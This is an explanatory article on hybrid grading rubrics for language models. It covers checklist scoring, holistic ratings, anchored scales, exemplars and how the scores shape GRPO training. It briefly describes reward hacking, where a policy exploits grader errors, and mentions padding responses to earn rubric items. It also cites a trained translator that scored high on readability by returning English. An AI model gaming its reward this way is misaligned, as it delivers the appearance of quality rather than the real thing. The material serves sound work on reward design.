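# Hybrid rubrics: combining checklist criteria with overall judgments, reference answers and examples

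## Checklists, overall scores and the ways of combining them

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays and presentations with rubrics, and AI developers now use them to grade text that language models write. Developers use them where no exact test exists, such as when judging whether a letter is tactful or whether a medical explanation leaves out something the patient needs.

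*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three kinds of rubric by how finely they divide up quality. A holistic rubric yields one judgment of the whole work, an analytic rubric yields a graded score on each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and style, and an atomic rubric consists of yes/no propositions. Teachers often call a list of yes/no items a checklist and keep the word "rubric" for documents that also describe what work at each level looks like, but writers on language models use "rubric" for both.

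An atomic criterion checks one thing, and a grader can judge it without the other items. A holistic score is one rating of the whole response. A hybrid rubric combines atomic criteria with a holistic score, or with material the grader can compare the whole response with, such as a model answer or a competing response.

The grader may be a person or a language model. A model grader receives the user's prompt, the response and the rubric, and returns verdicts or a score far more cheaply than a human expert could, but it has its own biases. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists preferences for longer responses, for the grader's own writing, and for responses in a particular position in the prompt.

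Developers use rubrics for evaluation and for reinforcement learning. In evaluation, the score measures a finished model, often to rank it against others. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward for a model still in training, called the policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase that reward. Grading errors are much more harmful in reinforcement learning. An error in evaluation can give a model the wrong rank, but a policy can learn to exploit the error, which leads to reward hacking, where the training score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

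### The checklist score

The usual way to add up a checklist is a weighted average. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ for its importance and a verdict sᵢ, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

checklist score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The score runs from 0 to 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this formula as a training reward, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Its "pitfall" items were worded positively (the response avoids a certain error) and had a weight of 0.9. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. If the only criterion is "the final answer is correct", the formula reduces to the right-or-wrong reward commonly used in training on mathematics. Benchmarks such as *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests AI agents that write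 research reports, also use this formula to score each task.

Suppose a user asks for a condolence note to a colleague whose father has died. The checklist has five criteria of equal weight: the note names the father, expresses sympathy, recalls something particular about him, offers a specific kind of help, and says that no reply is necessary. Response A meets four and leaves out the offer of help. It reads as if a friend wrote it, and a grader who rates the note as a whole gives it a holistic score of 0.9. Response B meets all five, one sentence apiece, but reads like a form letter, and its holistic score is 0.4.

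By the checklist B comes first, 1.00 to 0.80. By the overall rating A comes first, and most people would rather receive A.

### What each form catches and misses

Checklists are useful because anyone can read them and dispute them. Response A lost a fifth of its score because it offered no help; a reader can confirm this in the note and dispute the criterion's weight. Small yes/no questions also leave less room for a grader's taste. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three model graders from different developers rank 16 language models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the graders gave one overall score from 1 to 10, using the checklist only as guidance, the two graders that differed most agreed on the rank of 7 of the 16 models. When the graders answered the checklist item by item, the figure was 14. It reached 16 after a filter removed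 about a third of the items, but the filter relied largely on the same graders' verdicts about the same models, so 14 is the fairer figure to compare with 7. These figures measure the graders' agreement with each other, not with people.

A checklist doesn't test for anything its writer left off. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a model grade security reports against an inventory of a simulated company's cloud systems. Some reports omitted a real weakness that the rubric's writer had not known about. The grader caught all of these omissions when the rubric included a catch-all item, its least atomic criterion, on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. After a model revised the rubric and deleted that item as vague, the catch rate fell to between 8% and 25%.

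A checklist can also miss interactions between items. Every sentence of response B passes its own test, but the five fit together badly. Items can also overlap. If the condolence rubric listed both "expresses sympathy" and "acknowledges the loss", it would count much the same thing twice. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, express this mathematically. Let w be the items' weights, μ the list of how well each item separates better responses from worse ones, and Σ the matrix of how the items' errors vary together. Their upper bound on the chance that the weighted sum picks the wrong response shrinks as (wᵀμ)² / wᵀΣw grows. New items help if they tend to score better responses higher, but items that err together increase the denominator and so help less than the same number of items with independent errors.

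Badly chosen items can be worse than none. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two responses on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, and it was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric. With a rubric that a model had written from the prompt alone, accuracy fell to 42.9%. Accuracy was 66.8% with rubrics written with sample responses in view, and 73.3% with their own method, which splits broad items, filters out bad ones and adjusts the weights for overlap. Much of the apparent weakness of checklists therefore comes from careless construction. But Sadler argued in a 2009 paper on university marking, *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, that preset criteria often fail to give sound assessments of complex work and that this deficiency is inherent in the method.

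An overall rating can reflect qualities that no checklist item covers, such as the form-letter feel of response B. It can also give a small fault only a small weight. Asgari and colleagues graded answers that human annotators had already judged faithful to their source texts. When an answer had to pass ten separate yes/no checks, 41% of these faithful answers passed. When the same ten checks were written as one paragraph for the grader to weigh together, 75% passed. Part of that gap is due to the all-must-pass rule, though. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others, only about 60% of good answers pass all ten. Under the weighted average, one mistaken verdict out of ten equal items lowers the score by only a tenth.

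An overall rating doesn't come with an explanation. Response B's author can't learn from the 0.4 what to change, and nobody can check the rating piece by piece. Overall ratings are also unstable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate each response ten times. Even the steadiest models gave their own most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time. Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Llama 70B, one of the better graders, gave both responses the same rating in roughly 42% of pairs on a five-point scale and 27% on a ten-point scale. These are older models and the exact figures will have changed, but any grader will produce ties on a scale with few steps.

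An overall rating does not reliably reflect the whole response either. In the security-report task, graders gave a free-form verdict without a checklist. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had missed one of the planted findings, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75% of them. Six hand-written checks caught every flawed report and still passed about 96% of the correct ones. The free-form instructions did not mention completeness, and the graders mostly did not check for it.

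### Five hybrid designs

Since the two forms fail in different places, designers have tried to combine them. There are five main ways to do it.

- A holistic item enters an overall-quality judgment in the checklist as one more weighted item, and its share of the final score is the holistic weight, λ.
- An overall judgment takes the place of the item sum, as when the grader reads the whole checklist and returns one score (implicit aggregation), or a rule lets the judgment override the sum.
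- Level descriptors set out in words what a response at a given score looks like, and exemplars are sample answers at those scores; the graders in *PersonalPlan* (2026), a system for teaching programming, worked from concrete descriptions of a 5, a 3 and a 1.
- A reference answer, meaning a good answer to the same prompt, goes to the grader for comparison or to whoever writes the criteria.
- A baseline response gives the grader a rival to set beside the response, so that the question becomes which of the two is better.

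### How a score becomes a training signal

Gunjal and colleagues trained their policy with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy writes several responses to one prompt: 16 in the rubric experiments, 64 in the original work on mathematics. The grader scores each one. The algorithm then turns each score rᵢ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

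advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, it caps how much any one update can gain by changing the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, also needs a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the critic must be comparable in size to the policy and roughly doubles the memory and computation. GRPO replaces the critic's estimate with the group's average reward.

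In a group containing only the two condolence notes, checklist rewards of 0.80 for A and 1.00 for B have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1. With the holistic scores, 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, the signs reverse. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if B has the higher reward, training reinforces its stiff sentences along with its offer of help.

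A grader that is too generous by the same amount to every response does no harm, because only differences within the group count. But when all responses in a group receive the same reward, the advantages are zero, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Such ties are more likely when overall ratings cluster near the top of the scale or when a checklist is short. Five equally weighted items, for example, allow only six different scores.

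The opposite danger is that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise. Suppose a grader gives four equally good notes three scores of 0.80 and one of 0.81. Because the standard deviation is so small, the fourth note gets an advantage of about +1.7, the same as if it had scored 1.00. Such grading noise does little harm in an evaluation that averages over a thousand prompts, but in training it can affect the policy update from a single prompt as much as a real difference in quality would.

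### Benchmarks and measures of agreement

Three benchmarks supply test cases for graders and policies. HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Arena-Hard, in which a model grader compares responses to 500 difficult user prompts with a fixed baseline model's responses. Version 2.0 has 500 new prompts and adds 250 for creative writing, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*. RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most of these domains, the grader must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

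Pairwise accuracy is the most direct measure of whether a grader agrees with people. It is the share of response pairs in which the grader gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. For the condolence notes, if people prefer A, the holistic score gets the pair right and the checklist gets it wrong. Guessing yields 50%. The treatment of ties can change the result a great deal: Llama 70B, on the five-point scale, agreed with the preferred response in 50% of pairs if ties count as errors, in 93% if they count as correct, and in about 71% if a coin toss breaks them. (GPT-4 supplied the preferences in that test, not people.)

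Correlation compares two whole lists of scores and runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relationship between the lists is to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Two lists can correlate highly and still differ on many ranks. In the *Prosa* experiment, the overall scores gave an average Spearman correlation of 0.986 between graders, though two graders agreed on only 7 of 16 ranks. Benchmarks with similar correlations can also differ in how well they distinguish models. Li and colleagues found that Arena-Hard and an older benchmark, MT-Bench, had Spearman correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 with human rankings of 20 models, but Arena-Hard could separate 87% of model pairs with confidence and MT-Bench only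 23%. A correlation over models is also weak evidence about the scoring of single responses, because errors on individual notes average out before anyone ranks the models.

Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement between two graders for agreement by chance. It equals (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. If each passes 90% of items, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. The correction matters for checklists because most responses meet most items.

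Plain accuracy has a similar weakness when one kind of case dominates the test set. One rubric that Asgari and colleagues tested passed under 6% of the correct security reports and failed nearly all of the flawed ones. If 90% of the reports in a test set were flawed, the rubric's accuracy would be 89%. If half were flawed, it would be 52%, which is close to chance.

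## Written descriptions and example answers for each score level

A holistic score of 0.4 for response B means little unless graders share an idea of what a note worth 0.4 looks like. A rubric can describe each score level in words (a level descriptor) or give an example answer for it (an exemplar). Both practices are much older than language models. Industrial psychologists developed an elaborate version for rating employees, and examiners have long kept sample essays for each grade.

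### Behaviorally anchored rating scales

On early employee rating forms, a supervisor rated a trait such as leadership by marking a point on a line labeled with numbers or adjectives. Each supervisor decided alone what "good" meant. According to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of appraisal research, decades of studies found such ratings unreliable, too generous and bunched together, and many scholars blamed the lack of guidance. In 1963 Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed the behaviorally anchored rating scale as a remedy. It marks points along the line with short descriptions of things people in the job might do. Building one requires several groups of people who know the job.

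1. The first group collects critical incidents, which are reports of someone handling an important part of the job notably well or badly. For military officers alone, John Flanagan, who devised this technique, and his colleagues gathered more than 3,000.
2. The group sorts the incidents into dimensions of performance and defines each dimension.
3. A second group receives the definitions and the shuffled incidents, and sorts them afresh. If many of its members put an incident under a different dimension, the designers discard it as ambiguous. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, because it resembles checking a translation by having someone translate it back.
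4. Raters judge how good or bad each surviving incident is on a numerical scale, often from 1 to 7. The designers discard incidents on which the raters disagree widely.
5. The designers print each remaining incident beside the line at its average rating.

Suppose an office wanted such a scale for condolence notes. People who have received such notes write down passages they remember, and sort them under "speaks to this particular loss" and "offers practical help". They file "I'll take your Thursday calls for as long as you need" under the first heading, because the writer clearly knew the colleague's week. Half of the second group files it under practical help, so it goes. The sentence "he is in a better place now" survives the sorting but not the scaling. Some raters give it a 6 and others a 2, since it comforts some mourners and grates on others, and an average of 4 would represent nobody's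 view. The first dimension might end up like this:

| Point | A note at this level might |
|---|---|
| 7 | recall the day the father came to the office and mended the coffee machine, and say what the writer liked about him |
| 5 | mention that the colleague often talked about his garden |
| 3 | name the father and express sympathy in words that would fit any death |
| 1 | say "sorry for your loss" and move on to a deadline |

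A rater decides where a new note would fall among these sentences, rather than looking for the sentences themselves in the note. Responses A and B both pass the yes/no checklist item because they recall something particular about the father. But a rater might give Response A a 6 because it reads as if a friend wrote it, and Response B a 4 because it recalls the father in one flat sentence.

### What the comparisons found

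Researchers expected these scales to improve ratings a good deal, but the early comparisons disappointed them. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, Borman and Dunnette (1975) had 23 US Navy officers rate their subordinates on three forms. One had behavioral anchors, one had the same dimensions and definitions without the anchors, and one listed traits. The study measured generosity, halo (a general impression that colors the separate ratings), agreement between raters, and how well the ratings distinguished between subordinates. The anchored form did somewhat better on three of the four measures, but the choice of form never accounted for more than 5% of the variance in any of them.

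A 1973 study described by the National Research Council is closer to a comparison of levels and checklists. Campbell and colleagues had store managers and their assistants rate 537 department managers in two ways. On the anchored scale, raters gave one rating per dimension with the examples in view. On the other form, they marked how often the manager behaved as each example described, and the researchers averaged the answers. The anchored scale produced less of a halo effect and less generous ratings, and it separated the dimensions better. But the study had no independent measure of how good the managers were, so it could not establish which ratings were more accurate.

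Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed the research in 1975, and Landy and Farr did so in 1980. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, a later research report, cites both reviews for the conclusion that changing the scale had not been a particularly useful way to improve ratings. The 1980 review proposed a moratorium on research into scale formats. Landy later recalled that it drew on hundreds of articles from the preceding 30 years. In 1991 the National Research Council reported a consensus among several reviews that format has very little effect as long as the dimensions and anchors are clearly defined.

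That condition partly explains the small gains. In several comparisons, the researchers used the full anchor-building procedure to derive the dimensions for both forms, then left the anchors off one of them. The form without them therefore kept much of the benefit of that preparation, and the comparison tested only whether printing the examples added anything. Borman and Dunnette's first two forms differed in just this way.

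The raters' memories are another likely cause. The National Research Council cites evidence that supervisors turn what they see into judgments about general traits, such as maturity or initiative, and remember the judgments. A supervisor who later fills in a form about specific behavior may be reconstructing the behavior from the impression, and better anchors cannot restore forgotten details. A grader who has the response on the page doesn't face this problem, so the disappointing results for employee ratings may understate how much descriptors can help in grading text.

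Most of the older studies also measured the wrong thing, because they treated generosity and halo as errors and counted a scale as better if it reduced them. But an employee who is good at everything deserves uniformly high ratings, and a scale that makes those ratings less uniform makes them less accurate. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found that studies did not define these errors consistently. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, point out that such errors are only weakly related to accuracy, and that ratings with more "error" are sometimes more accurate. They therefore consider the older literature's pessimistic conclusions dubious.

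Their own scale adds to each dimension a definition and one example each of effective and ineffective behavior, without tying either example to a number. In a field study, coworkers rated 131 managers on an ordinary form and 190 others on the new one. The share of variance in the ratings that reflected the dimension being rated rose from 19% to 31%, and the average correlation between dimensions fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The two groups of managers came from different years, and other parts of the questionnaire changed in between, so the new scale may not have caused all of the improvement.

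Hoffman and colleagues' laboratory experiment is cleaner. They randomly assigned 151 students to conditions, had them rate two managers on video, and compared the ratings with a consensus of trained experts. The control group's form already had definitions and a list of behaviors, so the two forms differed only in the examples. The examples made the ratings more accurate, with a partial η² of 0.18, meaning the form accounted for about 18% of the variance in five accuracy measures taken together. A 45-minute training session for raters had a partial η² of 0.19. The examples mainly helped the students see each manager's particular strengths and weaknesses. The students' gain in accuracy at separating the better manager from the worse one overall was not statistically significant. A grader makes this overall judgment when it ranks two responses, but the experiment was not a demanding test of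 it because there were only two managers, one fairly good and one fairly poor.

### Exemplars and what they convey

Essay examiners usually illustrate each score level with complete essays. Before marking begins, senior examiners read a sample of the essays, agree on a few that are typical of each level, and give these benchmarks to the markers. The markers then compare the quality of each new essay with the benchmarks. The benchmarks are also used to check the markers, since anyone who scores them far from the agreed level needs more training.

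Sadler, the critic of preset criteria in university marking, argued for exemplars in a 1987 paper, *Specifying and Promulgating Achievement Standards*. A descriptor such as "shows considerable insight" depends on what its reader takes "considerable" to mean, and any words added to explain it need interpreting too. A sample essay shows how much insight the examiners had in mind. It can also show qualities that experienced examiners recognize but cannot put into words. Similarly, for the condolence note, "sounds as though the writer knew him" is a fair description of a 7, but the story of the coffee machine conveys more.

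Sadler did not want exemplars to replace descriptions. Essays may reach the same level in quite different ways, so a level may need several exemplars. Descriptions help readers see which features of those exemplars matter and which are accidental.

Graders can mistakenly match an example's accidental features. With the coffee machine note as the model of a 7, a grader may reward stories set in the office and undervalue a note that is just as close in some other way. Murphy and Constans tested a related effect in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* (1987). They showed 180 people videotaped lectures and gave them scales whose anchors described things the lecturer did on the tape that were unusually good or bad for that lecturer. The ratings shifted toward the anchors. It made no difference whether people read the scale before or after watching, so the anchors probably changed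 what people recalled rather than what they noticed.

Examples can be tied less closely to specific scores. Hoffman and colleagues labeled theirs only "effective" or "ineffective", because raters tend to treat an anchor as something they must find and forget that it is one example among many. The mixed standard scale, which Blanz and Ghiselli proposed in 1972, goes further by shuffling a good, an average and a poor example for each dimension into one list. The rater marks only whether the person is better than, equal to or worse than each example, and someone else works out the score.

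### Level descriptors for language-model graders

Kim, Shin and colleagues brought level descriptors into automated grading at scale with Prometheus, published in 2024. At the time, developers who wanted to grade by their own criteria mostly relied on GPT-4, a closed and costly model. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 100,000 graded responses with feedback, covering roughly a thousand rubrics, and trained a much smaller open model on them. The smaller model's scores correlated with human scores about as well as GPT-4's did.

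The model is long obsolete, but its prompt format is still in use. The grader receives the user's instruction, the response, one criterion, a written description of each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that would earn a 5. It must write feedback based on the descriptions before giving a score. This is close to a behaviorally anchored scale for a single dimension, with an example answer only for the top score.

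The security-report experiment by Asgari and colleagues shows the problem that written score descriptions address. One of their rubrics rated groundedness, completeness and usefulness for action on a generic scale from 1 to 5, and a report passed only if it scored 5. Of the 24 correct reports, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. With hand-written yes/no checks, all three graders passed nearly all of these reports. The graders had no shared standard for a 5 on the generic scale, and the pass rate depended on how readily each one gave that score.

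Changing the pass mark did not help. With a pass mark of 4, Sonnet passed 58.3% of the reports that had missed a planted finding, and with a pass mark of 3 it passed 95.8%. Only the strictest pass mark caught all of these flawed reports, but it also failed nearly half of the correct ones. Asgari and colleagues did not test a version with a description for each score level, so it is unknown how much of the gap such descriptions would close. Scoring each hand-written check from 1 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, worked as well as asking yes or no, which suggests that a numerical scale does little harm when the question is specific.

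### Removing the examples or the descriptions

Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, measured what examples contribute. They had 1,001 transcribed answers from admission interviews for health-care courses, which experts had rated from 1 to 7 on soft skills. The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for scores that have an order:

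QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two graders' scores) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The expected difference comes from pairing the two graders' scores at random. Identical scores give 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

One interview question, similar to the condolence note, asked candidates how they would respond to a friend who had recently lost a parent. Without examples, a Llama model's agreement with the experts on this question was only 0.215. With three scored examples, one weak, one average and one strong, agreement rose to 0.363. Sets of all strong or all weak examples did worse than this balanced set, and with four or five examples the grader's scores drifted toward the score of the last example. Picking the past answers most similar to the new one also worked poorly, because most candidates had scored well and so the similar answers covered too little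 of the scale. Agreement rose most, to 0.533, when Huynh and colleagues cleaned up the transcripts and gave each criterion its own prompt with its own three examples.

They then had Llama 4 Maverick score school essays, for which a detailed rubric was available, after removing either the examples or the rubric's detail.

| Condition | Seventh-grade essays on patience | Tenth-grade essays on laughter |
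|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric and three examples | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Detailed rubric, no examples | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| Generic rubric, three examples | 0.561 | 0.543 |
| Agreement between two human raters | 0.620 | 0.530 |

The detailed rubric and the examples both helped, and removing the examples hurt performance slightly more. But the detailed rubric helped more than the examples when scoring ideas in the seventh-grade essays and organization in the tenth-grade ones. For spelling and grammar in the seventh-grade essays, the generic rubric worked slightly better than the detailed one, perhaps because a language model needs little help to recognize a spelling mistake. No condition removed both the detailed rubric and the examples, so it is unclear how far one can substitute for the other.

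### Calibration and ranking

These gains could come from a grader ranking the responses better, or from it keeping the same ranking but giving scores closer to people's. Both improvements raise quadratic weighted kappa. Suppose people give four notes scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a grader gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, but the mean squared difference is 1, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, so the kappa is only 0.71. An exemplar that taught the grader to score one point lower would raise the kappa to 1 without changing the ranking.

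Huynh and colleagues observed that their models consistently scored too high, so some of the improvement is probably of this second kind. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured the two kinds separately. Three open models scored answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Adding examples raised the spread (standard deviation) of their scores from 32% to 62% of the human spread, but raised their correlation with the human scores only from 0.08 to 0.12. Training the models on human ratings had much the same result, with a spread slightly wider than the human one and a correlation of 0.13. The task was an extreme case, since the models hardly agreed with people even before they were given examples, but it shows that examples can bring the spread of a grader's scores much closer to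 the human spread while barely improving its agreement with people.

How much calibration matters depends on how the scores are used. An admissions office with a fixed pass mark needs scores that match its experts' scale, so calibration is useful there even if it doesn't change the ranking. In GRPO training, a uniform shift or stretch of the scores cancels out, so example answers help only if they improve the ranking or break ties between responses in the right direction. The kappa figures don't measure how often that happens.

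### Order, labels and the pull of an example

A scale with descriptors also involves choices that shouldn't affect the scores, such as whether to list the levels from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) varied these details in the Prometheus prompt, with the reference answer removed. On a benchmark of 2,780 responses, listing the levels in descending order changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of the scores of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores and 31% of Qwen3-8B's.

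Most of the changes were small. The descending order changed GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points, counting unchanged scores. Agreement with human scores barely changed. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with them was 0.567 in the standard format and between 0.563 and 0.595 in the others, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.509 to 0.522 under the change that altered nearly half of its scores. No format was best for every model. The experiment also had no neutral edit for comparison, such as a reworded opening sentence, so some of the changes may reflect general instability rather than the order or labels. Developers comparing two systems should keep the format fixed, but they have little reason to expect large gains in accuracy from searching for the best format.

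Example answers had a stronger effect. Li and colleagues began the project after they added an example of a 4-point response to a grading prompt for a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. They then generated example answers for each level from 1 to 4 and gave the grader one at a time. DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give the new response a score close to the example's. Murphy and Constans found a similar bias in people, but it cannot have the same cause here, because the response is in the model's prompt and doesn't have to be recalled. An example labeled 5 did not distort scores this way, and it works more like a reference answer.

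Together with the interview results, this is a reason not to give the grader only one example answer from the lower or middle part of the scale. With one weak, one average and one strong answer, the grader can judge where a new answer falls between them, whereas a single example scored 3 mostly makes the grader more likely to give a 3.

### Examples inside criteria, and two levels or three

Examples can help atomic criteria too. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Nine annotators and three model graders applied the criteria to 303 reports by AI research systems. Sharma and colleagues used the macro F1 score to measure agreement. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the grader was right when it gave that verdict with the share of cases truly deserving that verdict that it found. Macro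 F1 is the plain average of these scores over the verdicts.

Adding a short example to a criterion, such as the name of a study that would satisfy it, raised agreement on yes/no verdicts by 1 to 3 points out of 100. Having a language model expand the criteria with further qualifications and examples lowered agreement by 19 to 22 points. The expansion may have changed what some criteria required, so that the grader was judging something different from what the annotators had judged.

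Sharma and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare two score levels with three. Graders could mark a criterion as satisfied (1 point), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). For the two-level version, the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Agreement between graders and people averaged 0.73 with two levels and 0.55 with three. The researchers concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating.

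The gap overstates the case for yes/no grading. If all verdicts were equally common, guessing would score 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. On that rough assumption, the yes/no verdicts cover 46% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement and the three-level verdicts cover 32%, a smaller gap. The yes/no verdicts also come from merging two of the three levels, which removes every disagreement between "partially" and "not satisfied" and cannot create new ones. A fair test would ask the graders and annotators the yes/no question directly. The result might differ, because without "partially" they would have to choose yes or no in borderline cases.

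Partial credit raised the three research systems' scores by 6 to 8 points, from 61.5% to 67.7% for the best one, but did not change their order. In training, fewer responses would tie, because a third level for each item raises the number of possible scores on a five-item checklist from 6 to 11. Some of the new distinctions, though, would depend on the verdicts where graders and people agree least.

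Landy and Farr found that adding levels beyond five did not make human raters more reliable, and that reliability fell with fewer than three levels or more than nine. Their finding concerns broad dimensions such as leadership, which come in degrees. Many atomic criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a condolence note says that no reply is necessary, and a middle level would only give graders something to disagree about. If graders often want to answer "partially", the criterion may contain two requirements that its writer should separate, or it may concern a matter of degree, such as how personally the note recalls the father. Splitting the item does not help with a matter of degree, which is better scored on a short scale with a description or an example at each level.

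## Adding an overall-quality item to a checklist

The simplest hybrid keeps the checklist and adds one more question. Beside the five items for the condolence note, the grader also answers "How good is this note as a whole?" on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is

final score = (1 − λ) × checklist score + λ × holistic score

where λ is the holistic weight. Response A has a checklist score of 0.80 and a holistic score of 0.9, so its final score is 0.80 + 0.10λ. Response B has 1.00 and 0.4, so its final score is 1.00 − 0.60λ. The two are level when λ is 2/7, or about 0.29, and above that A comes first. For any pair, the tipping point is one response's lead on the checklist divided by the sum of that lead and the other's holistic lead, here 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5).

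Rubric writers usually set an item's weight rather than λ. An item of weight w beside items whose weights add up to W has λ = w / (W + w). With five items of weight 1, the overall item needs a weight of 2 for A to tie with B. If its weight is 1, B still wins by 0.90 to 0.82. A yes/no version of the item has a larger effect when the two notes get different answers. If A gets a yes and B a no, a weight of 1 is enough for a tie. But if both get the same answer, the item doesn't change their ranking.

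Now suppose the checklist has twenty items, and A still meets 80% of them and B all of them. The tipping point is still 2/7, but the overall item now needs a weight of 8 to reach it. If the designer leaves the weight at 2, λ falls to 1/11 and B wins by 0.95 to 0.81. A fixed weight therefore fades as checklists grow, which matters when a model writes a separate checklist for each prompt and some are much longer than others. The remedy is to fix λ and calculate the weight from it, as w = Wλ / (1 − λ). (The same arithmetic decides whether stuffing a response with material for one more item still pays.)

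### Effective weight

In training, λ can be a poor guide to how much the holistic score matters, because only differences within the group count in GRPO. Let σ_C and σ_H be the standard deviations of the checklist and holistic scores in a group, and let z_C and z_H be a response's two scores in standard deviations from the group mean. Then

advantage = [(1 − λ)σ_C z_C + λσ_H z_H] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the final scores. The holistic score's share of the two coefficients is its effective weight:

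effective weight = λσ_H / [(1 − λ)σ_C + λσ_H]

In a group containing only A and B, σ_C is 0.10 and σ_H is 0.25. With λ at 2/7, the effective weight is one half, so the two notes tie. Suppose that later in training the policy writes two notes with the same checklist scores as A and B, but the grader rates them 0.85 and 0.80 overall. σ_H is then 0.025, and the same λ gives an effective weight of 1/11. For the better-written note to tie, λ would have to be 0.8, which is equivalent to an item of weight 20 beside the other five.

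Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a related result for any number of components. The correlation between component i and the advantage is (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ), where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation after weighting, σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. If the components are uncorrelated, this simplifies to σᵢ / σ. For example, if a larger group had the same spreads as the second pair of notes and the two scores were uncorrelated, the advantage would have a correlation of 0.995 with the checklist score and 0.10 with the holistic score.

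In a translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, a policy improved on the component with more spread at the expense of the other. They trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model returned English text instead of Japanese, and the readability formula gave it 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. This rose to 68.8% when they standardized each reward separately within the group before adding them. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached only 42.6%, as expected, because the division scales both components equally and doesn't change their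 relative influence.

Holistic scores probably vary less than checklist scores, since overall ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale. Training can narrow the spread further. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed scorer's ratings fell in a narrower range as the policy improved. They also measured the variance of rewards across responses to the same prompt. In role-play, it was 0.0029 with one general rubric and 0.0061 with a rubric written for each prompt. In writing, it was 0.0010 and 0.0014. Each reward was used to train a separate policy, so the responses differed as well as the scoring.

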